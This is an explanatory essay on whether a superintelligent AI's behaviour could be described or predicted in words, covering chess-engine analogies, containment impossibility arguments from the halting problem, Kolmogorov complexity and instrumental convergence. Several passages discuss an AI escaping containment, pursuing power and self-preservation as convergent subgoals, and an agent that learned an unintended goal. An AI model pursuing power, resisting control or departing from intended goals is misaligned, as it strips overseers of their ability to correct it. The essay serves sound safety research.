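# Whether a highly capable AI could be described fully in natural language, and what follows for predicting it

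## What would it mean to describe an AI fully in natural language?

A natural language is one that people speak and write, such as English or Chinese, rather than mathematical notation or computer code. People mostly use natural language to reason about what other agents might do. A safety engineer or a general, for example, lists in words the ways something could go wrong, then judges how likely each one is. Some writers on AI risk doubt that this method would work on a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical system that greatly outperforms people in nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that its best plans might have no short description in English, so people could neither list nor judge them. Others reply that a superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics, which people know fairly well, and that those laws limit what it could do and how.

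Existing systems already raise a milder version of the question. A *language model*, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns to predict and produce text from an enormous number of examples. Although it writes fluent English, it does not come with an English description of how it works, because engineers do not write its rules. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains that they start with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. An automated process then slightly adjusts each weight, over billions of repetitions, according to whether it made the right answer more or less probable. The finished model gives intelligent answers, but its engineers understand little about how particular weights relate to its behaviour.

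The chess program Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human player, is easier to think about. It looks ahead through many possible continuations, scores the resulting positions with a small neural network (a web of simple calculations with its own weights), and picks the move that leads to the best score.

### What there is to describe

An agent's *policy* is the complete rule that specifies what it does in every situation it could meet. For Stockfish, that would be a table with a move for every combination of legal position and thinking time, since Stockfish may change its choice if it can search for longer. The policy is separate from the inner workings, which are the code, the weights, and the numbers the program computes while choosing a move. A *strategy* is the course of action an agent takes towards one goal in one setting. In a particular game, Stockfish might give up a pawn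 to shut in the enemy king and then attack on that side of the board.

A good description of one of these may not describe the others. Two programs with quite different code could share a policy. A strategy may not correspond to anything in a program's workings. A reader made this point in a comment on *Expected Creative Surprises*, a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing that most chess engines carry no persistent strategy from one move to the next. Another reader added that many do save some of their earlier analysis, though that is not the same as having a plan. So a commentator who reports that Stockfish is besieging the king may give a true and useful summary of the moves, even though the siege isn't represented anywhere in the code.

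### What a description is for

Suppose a decent club player plays chess against Stockfish. The most that a description of the program could give her is its next move. She cannot predict that move, because anyone who could predict Stockfish's moves would play as well as it does by copying them. She can still forecast that she will lose, because for that she needs to know only that Stockfish plays to win and that it plays much better than she does. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares draw this contrast in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

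Between those extremes lie two uses that are easy to confuse. One is recognition, where a friend shows her Stockfish's move before it appears on the board and asks whether it is any good. The other is explanation, where the friend goes through the game with her afterwards and asks why the move worked. A player can fail to recognize a good move and still explain it an hour later. Ted Sanders describes this pattern in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, using the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind revealed in 2017. He writes that experts could follow most of its moves, and that many of the baffling ones made sense once an expert had played out a few variations. By his standard, an expert follows a move if they can give pros and cons that make it a leading candidate, even if they can't tell why it beats the runner-up.

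The difference between recognition and explanation matters for safety because an explanation may arrive too late. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) reports that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. This scheme protects people only to the extent that they can recognize whether a result is good or bad before they act on it.

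### Full descriptions and compact ones

In one sense, an AI can plainly be described fully in natural language. A language model is a finite list of numbers and a finite set of instructions for combining them. Anyone could write both out in English, with one sentence for each weight, such as "the connection from unit 14 to unit 92 has strength 0.0317". The description would be complete but useless. Reading a billion such sentences, at one every five seconds without sleep, would take about 158 years, and the reader would still know nothing about what the model was going to do.

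A reader made much the same point in a comment on *Vinge's Principle*, a page on Arbital, the online reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas. The reader asked whether a person could predict a chess program's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. In principle a person could, but the reader conceded that it would take an unfeasible amount of time. The page had already limited its claim to prediction "without machine aid".

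What people need for reasoning is a *compact description*: a statement short enough for a person to hold in mind and use, in words that person understands. Brevity alone does not suffice. "Stockfish plays whichever move its search scores highest" is a short sentence and covers every position on the board, but nobody can get a move out of it without running the search. "Stockfish tries to win" is shorter still. It is enough to forecast the result and no help at all with the next move. Whether a compact description exists therefore depends on what someone wants to describe and on what they want to do with the description. (Mathematicians have exact measures of the length of a description, though these count symbols and take no account of whether a person could use them.)

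### The argument from missing concepts

The worry began among novelists. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, once planned a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the letter in which the editor John Campbell turned him down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge generalised the difficulty in his 1993 essay, writing that once machines surpass human intelligence, "our models must be discarded". He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly now felt "an opaque wall across the future".

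Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, which have different consequences for description. A "weakly superhuman" mind is a human-like mind that runs very fast. Each of its thoughts would fit into human words, but there would be too many thoughts to describe. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ in kind. Vinge could not say precisely how, but as a comparison he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a single human insight.

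*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is one of a series of posts on how someone can be confident of where a clever agent will end up without knowing any of the steps it will take. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind or say precisely what it can and cannot do. The agent is *strongly* uncontainable when it can win by means that the observer would not recognise as a solution even if shown them in advance.

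His example is an air conditioner. Someone in the 11th century who wanted a cooler house might think of running river water over its indoor surfaces. Shown a sketch of an air conditioner, the same person would see no merit in it. A version of the example on LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI, adds that even someone who came up with the exact blueprint by luck would not expect the machine to cool anything until told how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

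In numbered steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. In rich domains, the best strategies open to a much more capable agent rest on facts or patterns that people lack.
2. Strategies of that kind have no short statement in human concepts.
3. So people who reason in words can neither list these strategies beforehand nor assess them when shown them.
4. So "we see no way it could do that" is weak evidence that a system is safe.

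Much depends on what "rich domain" means. Alignment Forum's *Rich domain* requires that the field of action be too large and irregular for people to search out all the best strategies, and that its known rules not let people easily prove that some event can never happen. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. A player who knows the basic strategy can always draw, however clever the opponent. Chess is too large to search, and a game in a room against a living opponent is richer still, because it allows moves that the rule book leaves out. Among these, Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists bribing the opponent, drugging the opponent, and swapping pieces while nobody is looking. Stockfish has access to none of these moves, so a novice who cannot stop it from winning on the board can still be sure that it will not win by such means.

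"Facts or patterns" covers two kinds of ignorance. The 11th-century householder lacks facts about gases. The club player knows all the rules of chess but not everything that follows from them, so Stockfish can exploit consequences she has never worked out. Yudkowsky notes that even a program less competent than a human could be unpredictable if it searched a part of the field that people find hard to handle.

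The claim that such strategies have no short statement in human concepts could refer to the concepts people have now or to any concepts people could ever learn. The air conditioner example supports only the first, narrower claim. A visitor from the 20th century could have taught the householder about compressed gas, and a short statement of how the machine works would then have made sense. The broader claim, that people could not understand some strategies however much they were taught, is closer to Vinge's example of the dog and needs separate evidence.

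Failing to find a dangerous strategy is weak evidence that none exists if the search would probably have missed it. Suppose someone thinks it as likely as not that such a strategy exists, and a panel of experts then looks for one and finds nothing. If the panel would have spotted nine out of ten such strategies, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to about 9%. If it would have spotted only one in ten, the probability falls to about 47%. The argument is that people facing a superintelligence would be in the second position, and would have trouble even recognizing it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares this to people in the 10th century trying to set an upper limit on the technology of the 20th.

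*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought this line of thought to general readers. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which strategy a superintelligence would use against humanity or which technologies it would invent, which are "hard calls". But they think who would win is an "easy call", just as one can predict that Stockfish will win a chess game without predicting its moves.

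### The reply from physical law

Sanders sets out the opposing case at some length. In the same form:

1. Physical law binds every agent, however capable, and new discoveries will very probably refine the known laws without overturning them.
2. Those laws dictate what any strategy must have, such as a source of energy, and put ceilings on what it can achieve.
3. People know the relevant laws well and have already explored many of the designs that the laws permit.
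4. So the best designs that a superintelligence could find will mostly resemble designs that people have at least considered.
5. So people can set limits on what a superintelligence could do, and can recognise much of how it would do it.

Sanders's main example is energy. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need power from the sun, the earth or the moon. No heat engine it designed could beat the Carnot limit, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work. It would also have to move the energy, probably over a branching network much like today's grids and pipelines. He concludes that inventions that are optimal under known laws "may end up looking familiar rather than alien".

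The final step contains two conclusions, and a person could accept one without the other. The first, that physics limits a superintelligence, follows from the laws of physics alone. The second, that people would recognise its methods, also depends on how thoroughly people have explored what those laws allow. In chess, for example, the rules guarantee that Stockfish will never move a bishop from a light square to a dark one, however strong it becomes, but whether its moves look familiar to a grandmaster depends on how well grandmasters know the game.

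Each side knows the other's argument. The *Resources for Chapter 6* section of the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists "even a superintelligence can’t break the laws of physics" among the objections that the printed chapter answers. An episode of the SSC Podcast (2025), which carries readings from Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*, presents both positions. Skeptics point out that many of the feats in speculative writing about superintelligence may be physically impossible. The speculators reply with the example of a chimpanzee that climbs a tree and feels safe from the humans below because it cannot foresee arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, all of which obey the laws of physics.

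## What can be predicted about an agent smarter than the predictor?

The club player's trouble predicting Stockfish's moves is an example of *Vingean unpredictability*, named after Vernor Vinge, which is the inability to predict an agent's exact moves because the agent is smarter than the predictor. The full argument has five steps.

1. Suppose she could name, without a computer's help, the move Stockfish would choose in any position.
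2. She could then play that move herself, whoever her opponent was.
3. Her moves would be the same as Stockfish's, so she would play as well as Stockfish.
4. In fact she plays much worse.
5. So there are positions in which she cannot name Stockfish's move.

The conclusion is only that she can't predict every move. She may still predict many of them. If she captures Stockfish's queen and it can capture hers in return, she can safely predict that it will. When its king is in check, the rules sometimes leave it only one legal reply. In a quieter position, she may narrow the choice to four or five sensible moves.

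Even if she predicted most of Stockfish's moves correctly, she would not play as well as it does. If she gets 90% of moves right and her errors are independent, her chance of predicting all the moves in a 40-move game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. On average she would get four wrong, and one bad move can lose the game.

The argument also assumes that she works unaided, since a second copy of Stockfish could show her its moves. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, were in her position. According to Arbital, they gave up their ability to intuit its exact moves by building a machine that played better than they did.

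### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

Her forecast of the result rests on different information. Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, which turns past results into a number for each player. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Two equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. A lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so the stronger player should collect roughly 99 points from 100 games. Someone who has never learned how a knight moves could do this sum.

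The same person can be about 99% sure who will win and still have no idea what the stronger player will do next. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and a forecaster who knows nothing would give each a 5% chance. If she faced 20 equally likely options at each of 40 turns, her chance of guessing the whole sequence would be about one in 10^52.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player cannot tell the two apart by their moves. In any position, he can only guess at the best move, so he predicts the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player therefore changes his forecast of who wins but not his forecast of any move.

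Although the moves of a chess game determine its result, a forecaster's probabilities for each next move don't determine what result she should expect. A thought experiment on Arbital shows why. For every position that arises, a forecaster writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. She has the same expectations about either program's next move, but she should expect Deep Blue to beat her and RandomBlue to play rather badly.

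An invented example shows why both beliefs can be right. Suppose a game contains ten positions in which two moves look equally good to her, though one is sound and the other loses. She gives each move a probability of one half, for Deep Blue because she doesn't know enough chess to tell which move is sound, and for RandomBlue because it tosses a coin. Deep Blue's search finds the sound move all ten times, while RandomBlue has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. She can work this out without knowing which move is sound in any of the ten positions.

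She should also react in opposite ways to a surprising move, depending on which program makes it. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she should expect a worse result than she did before, because its search has probably found something she missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she should expect to win sooner. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that the rules of chess determine a structure of possible games too large for any mind to survey. She learns something about that structure when a stronger player surprises her. Someone who could follow every consequence of the rules would have nothing to learn about it, and their beliefs about the moves would determine their beliefs about the result.

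Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that any of this was special to intelligence. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, though everyone knows it will drop into the hole at the bottom. Another replied that someone could calculate that the ball ends up at the bottom from the probabilities at each bumper, but could not tell from the probabilities of each of Kasparov's moves that he would win without also knowing that he was trying to.

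A third reader proposed a better comparison, a thermostat. If the dial is set to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature next Tuesday, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The same is true of anything that keeps correcting its course towards a target: we can predict where it will end up without predicting the steps. Superior intelligence adds a further difficulty. Someone who knew Tuesday's weather and the number of guests could work out when the heating would come on, whereas the club player can see the whole chessboard and still cannot work out Stockfish's reply.

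### Strategies that nobody would recognise

Vingean unpredictability concerns an agent's next move, while *cognitive uncontainability* concerns the whole range of things it might do. An agent is cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot fully imagine or search its options. This depends on the observer and the domain, so Stockfish can be uncontainable in chess but containable in other domains.

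In the *strong* form, the observer doesn't know the background facts needed to recognise the winning strategy even when shown it, like the medieval householder with the sketch of an air conditioner. Yudkowsky's example holds only if nobody runs the machine or explains how it works.

Even without that help, the householder could make a good forecast. Suppose a visitor from the 20th century has already kept several promises that sounded impossible, and now promises a cool bedroom by evening. The householder may reasonably expect a cool bedroom while having no idea what the metal box is for. But without knowing how the visitor will do it, the householder can't tell whether the visitor could also cool a cathedral or freeze a pond in August. Strong uncontainability therefore mainly weakens claims about what an agent *cannot* achieve.

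An Arbital page gives two arguments that advanced AI would be strongly uncontainable and two that it would not. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy quotes all four in his paper *Unpredictability of AI* (2019).

One supporting argument is that a cleverer agent would probably find new methods in fields that people understand poorly, such as human psychology. Psychology is complicated, and the tricks already discovered for exploiting it often came as a surprise. The other argument is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the methods of the 20th, although both had the same kind of brain, and that the present generation has no reason to think it is the first to know the true laws of the universe. The historical comparison proves that people can fail to foresee later methods, but it does not show how much remains to be discovered.

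People know some fields, however, well enough to predict what even a smarter agent can't do. Chemists have observed the rules of their subject with great precision and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. This kind of argument is strong, but it rules out only a method, and the agent may be able to get the same result another way. Physicists have made minute amounts of gold from lead in a particle accelerator.

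The remaining argument draws on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. If faster-than-light travel were possible, their absence would be harder to explain, which is weak evidence that even the most advanced agents cannot achieve it. The inference covers only abilities whose use would be noticeable from Earth, so it doesn't apply to a great talent for persuasion, for example.

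Since each of these arguments concerns a particular field, an agent could be strongly uncontainable in persuasion and easy to contain in chemistry. Tic-tac-toe is at the easy extreme, since only 5,478 positions can arise and people have worked out the best play for all of them. The copying argument fails there at its fourth step, because nobody can play better than a person who already plays perfectly. Exact moves may still be uncertain, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw with best play and a perfect player might choose any of them.

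Tic-tac-toe stays simple only while the agent can affect nothing beyond the grid. Yudkowsky imagines a program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. Writers disagree about how many such options the real world offers, and about whether a big enough handicap, such as playing chess without a queen, would cancel the stronger side's advantage.

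### Two claims of impossibility

Yampolskiy also offers a formal proof that people cannot predict a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

This is the copying argument with decisions in place of chess moves, and it has the same limit. It shows that no person could predict *all* of the decisions, but someone might still predict most of them, or the few that matter for safety. Yampolskiy accepts much of this, since he defines unpredictability as the inability to predict "precisely and consistently" and grants that people may do better than chance. His proof also assumes that the person reaches the decisions unaided, because someone who read them off a simulation could predict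 them without becoming any smarter.

He also draws a bolder conclusion, that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This follows only if nobody can be sure an agent is safe without predicting each of its actions. His own literature survey includes reasons to doubt that assumption. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can at least exclude some futures by appeal to the laws of physics. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some physical processes follow simpler, predictable rules on a coarser scale, even though nobody can compute their fine detail by any shortcut.

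*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases a different argument about AI safety on the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. This is the *halting problem*, which mathematicians call undecidable because no such procedure exists.

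1. Suppose a procedure, Harm, always answers correctly whether a given program with a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and, if that run ever ends, does something that harms people.
3. The new program harms people if *T* stops, and only if *T* stops.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* stops.
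5. Since *T* and *I* could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, with inputs as complicated as the state of the world. It concludes that no algorithm can decide in every case whether to let such an AI act.

The mathematics is sound, but the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every program. It may still be possible to find the answer for a particular program with an argument suited to it. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is perfectly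 predictable.

Alfonseca and colleagues write that the halting result still allows some programs to be predicted, though not all. The public got a stronger message from the Max Planck Society's press release on the paper, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which said that no single algorithm can determine "whether an AI would produce harm to the world". A reader could easily take "an AI" to mean any AI, including one whose code an engineer can inspect.

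The busy beaver problem, one of the paper's own examples, has since become a good illustration of the difference. It concerns Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer that read and write symbols on a tape according to a short table of rules. The number of "states" measures the size of the table. The problem is to find how long a machine with a given number of states can run on a blank tape and still stop. No algorithm can solve it for every number of states. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the answer was unknown even for five states, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever and nobody had proved that they did.

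In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues proved that the value is 47,176,870 steps. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and checked the whole proof with software. Because no universal method for this can exist, they wrote a series of programs that each handled a large family of machines, then found separate proofs for the 13 machines left over. One of the 13 falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps.

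They also expect some six-state machines to be mathematically hard cases, and the current record-holder runs for so long that no computer could follow it step by step. One 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, which dates from 1742 and was still unproved when they wrote, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. So even when a program's behavior is definite and no theorem rules out predicting it, there may be no known way to do so.

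Designers could avoid the halting problem by building only programs that are certain to stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that an ordinary neural network always stops, because it passes each input through a fixed number of layers. Given a precise test of which outputs are acceptable, one could in principle check the network on every possible input. In practice there are far too many, since an input of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, can take some 10^301 different values. An AI agent also runs its network in a loop, and if the loop has no fixed end, the halting problem applies again. Melo and colleagues would therefore cap the number of steps.

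In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this guarantees too little. A single finite system is decidable, but checking it may take an impossible amount of computing. If the system can rewrite its own code, no algorithm can always tell from a safety certificate for today's version whether the next version will be safe. This theorem, too, covers every possible way of rewriting code, so a designer might avoid it by allowing only rewrites that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita answers that such a system would no longer be fully general. CSER doubts that so much generality is necessary, because it thinks an AI could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs. The disagreement is about how general an AI must be to count as superintelligent,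 which computability theory cannot settle.

Unlike the copying argument, the halting argument does not depend on a difference in intelligence. It applies even if the program is unintelligent or the inspector is superintelligent. CSER adds that complicated programs may have consequences that nobody foresees in practice, regardless of what is possible in principle.

### When nobody knows the goal

Forecasting the result has a weak point of its own, because the forecaster has to know what the agent is aiming at. Yudkowsky says so in *Belief in Intelligence*: he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knows that Kasparov wants to win. Suppose the club player hears a rumour that someone has secretly set Stockfish to lose. Let *q* be the probability that it is playing to win and *s* the probability that it achieves whichever result it is playing for. Leaving draws aside, the probability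 that it wins is

*qs* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*).

With *s* at 0.99 and *q* at 0.9, this comes to about 0.89. If Stockfish were perfect (*s* = 1), the figure would rise only to 0.9. If *q* is 0.5, the figure is 0.5 at every level of skill. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the smarter an AI is, the easier it becomes to predict that it will reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward, but this doesn't help an observer who does not know the destination.

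An observer can try to infer an agent's goal from past results. Arbital suggests that if the consequences of the agent's past actions fit a compact description, that description may be its goal, and its future actions may have similar consequences. For example, someone who noticed that a room stayed at 20°C through summer and winter could conclude that it had a thermostat without seeing the device.

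Predictions can fail because two goals can produce the same results until circumstances change. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When it was placed where keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Someone predicting its behaviour from its training would have expected it to open the chests. Thorstad thinks that broad training makes such errors less likely, and notes that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. However, being able to explain a mistake does not guarantee that a system will avoid it.

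In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested another way to forecast the world after superintelligence, which is to ask what values its creators will hold, since a powerful enough agent would arrange matter to suit its values. This works only if the creators manage to give the machine the values they intended, and they can fail, as in the example of the agent with the keys.

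One proposal is to predict an agent's behavior without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, people discover a giant alien machine. An engineer who found superconducting cables in it could infer that they carried electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for, because such cables would suit many purposes. The general idea, called *instrumental convergence*, is that certain subgoals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. If this is right, an observer could expect a superintelligence to pursue those subgoals without knowing its final goal.

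Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats an agent's unknown goal as a random draw in which each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. He assumes that the agent chooses whatever gives it the best expected result. For example, if one path leaves outcomes A and B open and another leads only to C, the odds are two to one that the agent takes the first path. If both paths leave two outcomes open, the odds are even, and the observer has no basis for predicting one path over the other.

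Tarsney proves that the gap is general. No measure of power that counts as a convergent subgoal can rank all the options an agent might face, so in many situations power can't be used to forecast what the agent will choose. He finds that the forecast is more useful when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. In the toy case, such power would be a path that left every outcome open, so the agent could still get the one it liked best.

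Other philosophers find fewer grounds for prediction. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are random. He finds that rationality inclines the agent towards certain choices, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve its present desires. Asked in an online discussion which of these leanings would prevail in a particular decision, he said he had "no idea". Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, so even the short list of predictable subgoals is in dispute. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin says that the argument for instrumental convergence depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that its defenders have yet to explain this in a way that supports their conclusion.

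Thorstad makes the most direct objection, which is that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, let alone pursue it to the point of catastrophe. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The example shows a real gap in the argument, since an agent with several goals may refuse to sacrifice the rest for power. But this does not reassure a forecaster who doesn't know what an agent wants, because that forecaster can't assume the agent has such scruples.

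Thorstad offers some evidence that they would be. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone alive tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows what the model writes when asked such a question, but a forecaster needs to know what it would do.

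## When does behaviour have no short description?

Part of the argument from missing concepts is that a superintelligence's best strategies could not be stated briefly in human concepts. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently devised an exact measure of how short a description can be. This measure, an object's *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops.

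A row of 10,000 ones has low complexity, because a program needs only the instruction "print 1" and the number of repetitions. The first million digits of pi look random, but their complexity is also low, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, meaning that no program much shorter than the record itself can print it.

The definition uses programs because English descriptions can contradict themselves. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of "the least natural number that cannot be described in less than twenty words". If such a number exists, that phrase describes it in thirteen words.

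### Counting the descriptions

Suppose an agent can meet 100 situations and must go left or right in each. Its policy is a list of 100 choices, so there are 2^100 possible policies. There are only 2^61 − 1 descriptions of up to 60 bits (one empty description, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on up to 2^60 with 60 bits), and each can pick out at most one policy. Descriptions of up to 60 bits therefore cover fewer than one policy in 2^39, or about one in 550 billion. A more expressive language would not raise this limit, because the count does not depend on what the descriptions mean.

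Sixty bits is only about a dozen letters of text, but the result is much the same on a larger scale. A page of 3,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, carries about 14,300 bits. If an agent can meet a million situations of the same kind, all possible pages together describe fewer than one in 2^985,000 of its possible policies.

The argument is weaker if a rough description is enough. If a description may be wrong about up to five of the 100 situations, it covers about 79 million policies, but the 60-bit descriptions together still cover fewer than one policy in 6,900. If it may be wrong about up to ten, it covers about 19 trillion policies, and the count no longer shows that any policy lacks a short description.

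### Why real agents are not typical policies

The count applies to a policy picked at random from all possible policies, and nobody builds agents that way. An agent's program is a description of its policy. If Stockfish runs with fixed settings and uses no random numbers, its code and weights determine every move. The complexity of its policy therefore can't be much greater than the size of those files.

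The same bound holds for a language model. A model with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 2 gigabytes, plus a little code. A table of its replies to every possible input would be too large to fit in the universe. Two gigabytes is a tiny description by comparison, but it would still fill more than 600,000 printed pages.

The true complexity may be lower still. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. A program far smaller than its weights could in principle recreate them exactly, if it contained the rules, the training procedure and a way to generate the same random numbers. This works less well for a language model, because the program would also have to contain the training text.

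No general method can find the shortest description. The proof resembles the puzzle about twenty words.

1. Suppose a program could calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of any string of bits.
2. Use it in a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity above a billion bits.
3. The second program is itself much shorter than a billion bits.
4. So a short program has printed a string that no short program can print, which is a contradiction.

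Finding a short program for an object proves that its complexity is low, but failing to find one doesn't prove that its complexity is high. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, points out in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) that nobody can prove a particular string is random in the sense of having no short program, though one can prove that coin tossing produces such strings with high probability. The claim that a given AI's strategy has no short description therefore usually can't be proved mathematically.

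The definition is still useful. Aaronson argues in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that it turns vague intuitions, such as the idea that most strings have no pattern, into theorems. Compression software also gives a rough upper estimate of a file's complexity. If gzip shrinks a file to a tenth of its size, the file's complexity is at most about a tenth of its original length.

### Short descriptions that nobody can unpack

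A short program can be as useless to a forecaster as a long table. For example, a competent programmer could write a program of a few hundred lines that plays perfect chess.

1. List every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until each line of play ends.
2. Label each final position as a win, a draw or a loss.
3. Work backwards, giving each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force.
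4. Play a move that leads to the best result.

Perfect play in chess has a short, exact description, but following it takes far too much computation. If each side had 20 moves to choose from on each of 40 turns, there would be 20^80 lines of play, or about 10^104. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^78 years. Better programs avoid examining the same position twice, but chess remains unsolved and nobody expects a solution soon. We still don't know whether perfect play leads to a win or a draw.

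Bennett devised a measure of this kind of difficulty called *logical depth*, the plausible number of computational steps in an object's history (Bennett 1994, in *Complexity in the Universe*). A long row of zeros is shallow because a short program prints it quickly. A record of coin tosses is also shallow, because the shortest way to print it is to quote it, which is quick. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since the obvious short program has to calculate the first million and discard them, but nobody has proved that they are.

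Formally, an object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. A program could play perfect chess quickly if it contained a ready-made table of moves, but the table would be vastly longer than the search program. Perfect chess is therefore very deep, provided that no short, fast method exists. Bennett adds that condition to account for cases such as an old rock, which may have taken a billion years to reach its present state but is shallow if a computer could simulate its ageing in a moment.

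The shortest description is often a bad one to use, because a shorter program can take longer to run. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) proves that for some objects, allowing a program to be a few bits longer can enormously reduce the logical depth, which is the running time of the fastest program within the length limit.

The halting problem provides an extreme case. A list recording whether each program of up to 30 bits ever stops would need about two billion entries. Chaitin found a number, omega, whose first 30 or so binary digits contain the same information. But to extract it, someone would have to run all the programs side by side until enough of them had stopped, and no formula can give an upper limit on how long that would take. Bennett describes omega as exponentially more compact than the list but too inefficient to use.

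Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if no method can find its result with much less work than carrying out its steps. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time is reducible, because a formula gives the total at once. Wolfram argued that many processes with very simple rules have no such formula, so finding their results takes about as much work as running them.

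Depth is a property of an object and irreducibility is a property of a process, so an answer can be shallow even if the process of finding it is irreducible. For example, the answer to whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess is not deep, since a trivial program could print "yes" or "no". But finding out which is correct may take an irreducible amount of searching. Irreducibility is the more direct obstacle to predicting an agent, because a short answer doesn't help the predictor until she knows it is right.

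Behaviour can lack a short description even when the physics is simple. Bennett notes that a single particle can be set up in a complicated box so that it enters a certain region if and only if White has a winning strategy in chess. The particle obeys ordinary mechanics, but a shortcut for predicting its path would also be a shortcut for solving chess.

However, irreducibility in fine detail does not rule out a useful forecast, as Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained physical processes show.

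### The vocabulary a description assumes

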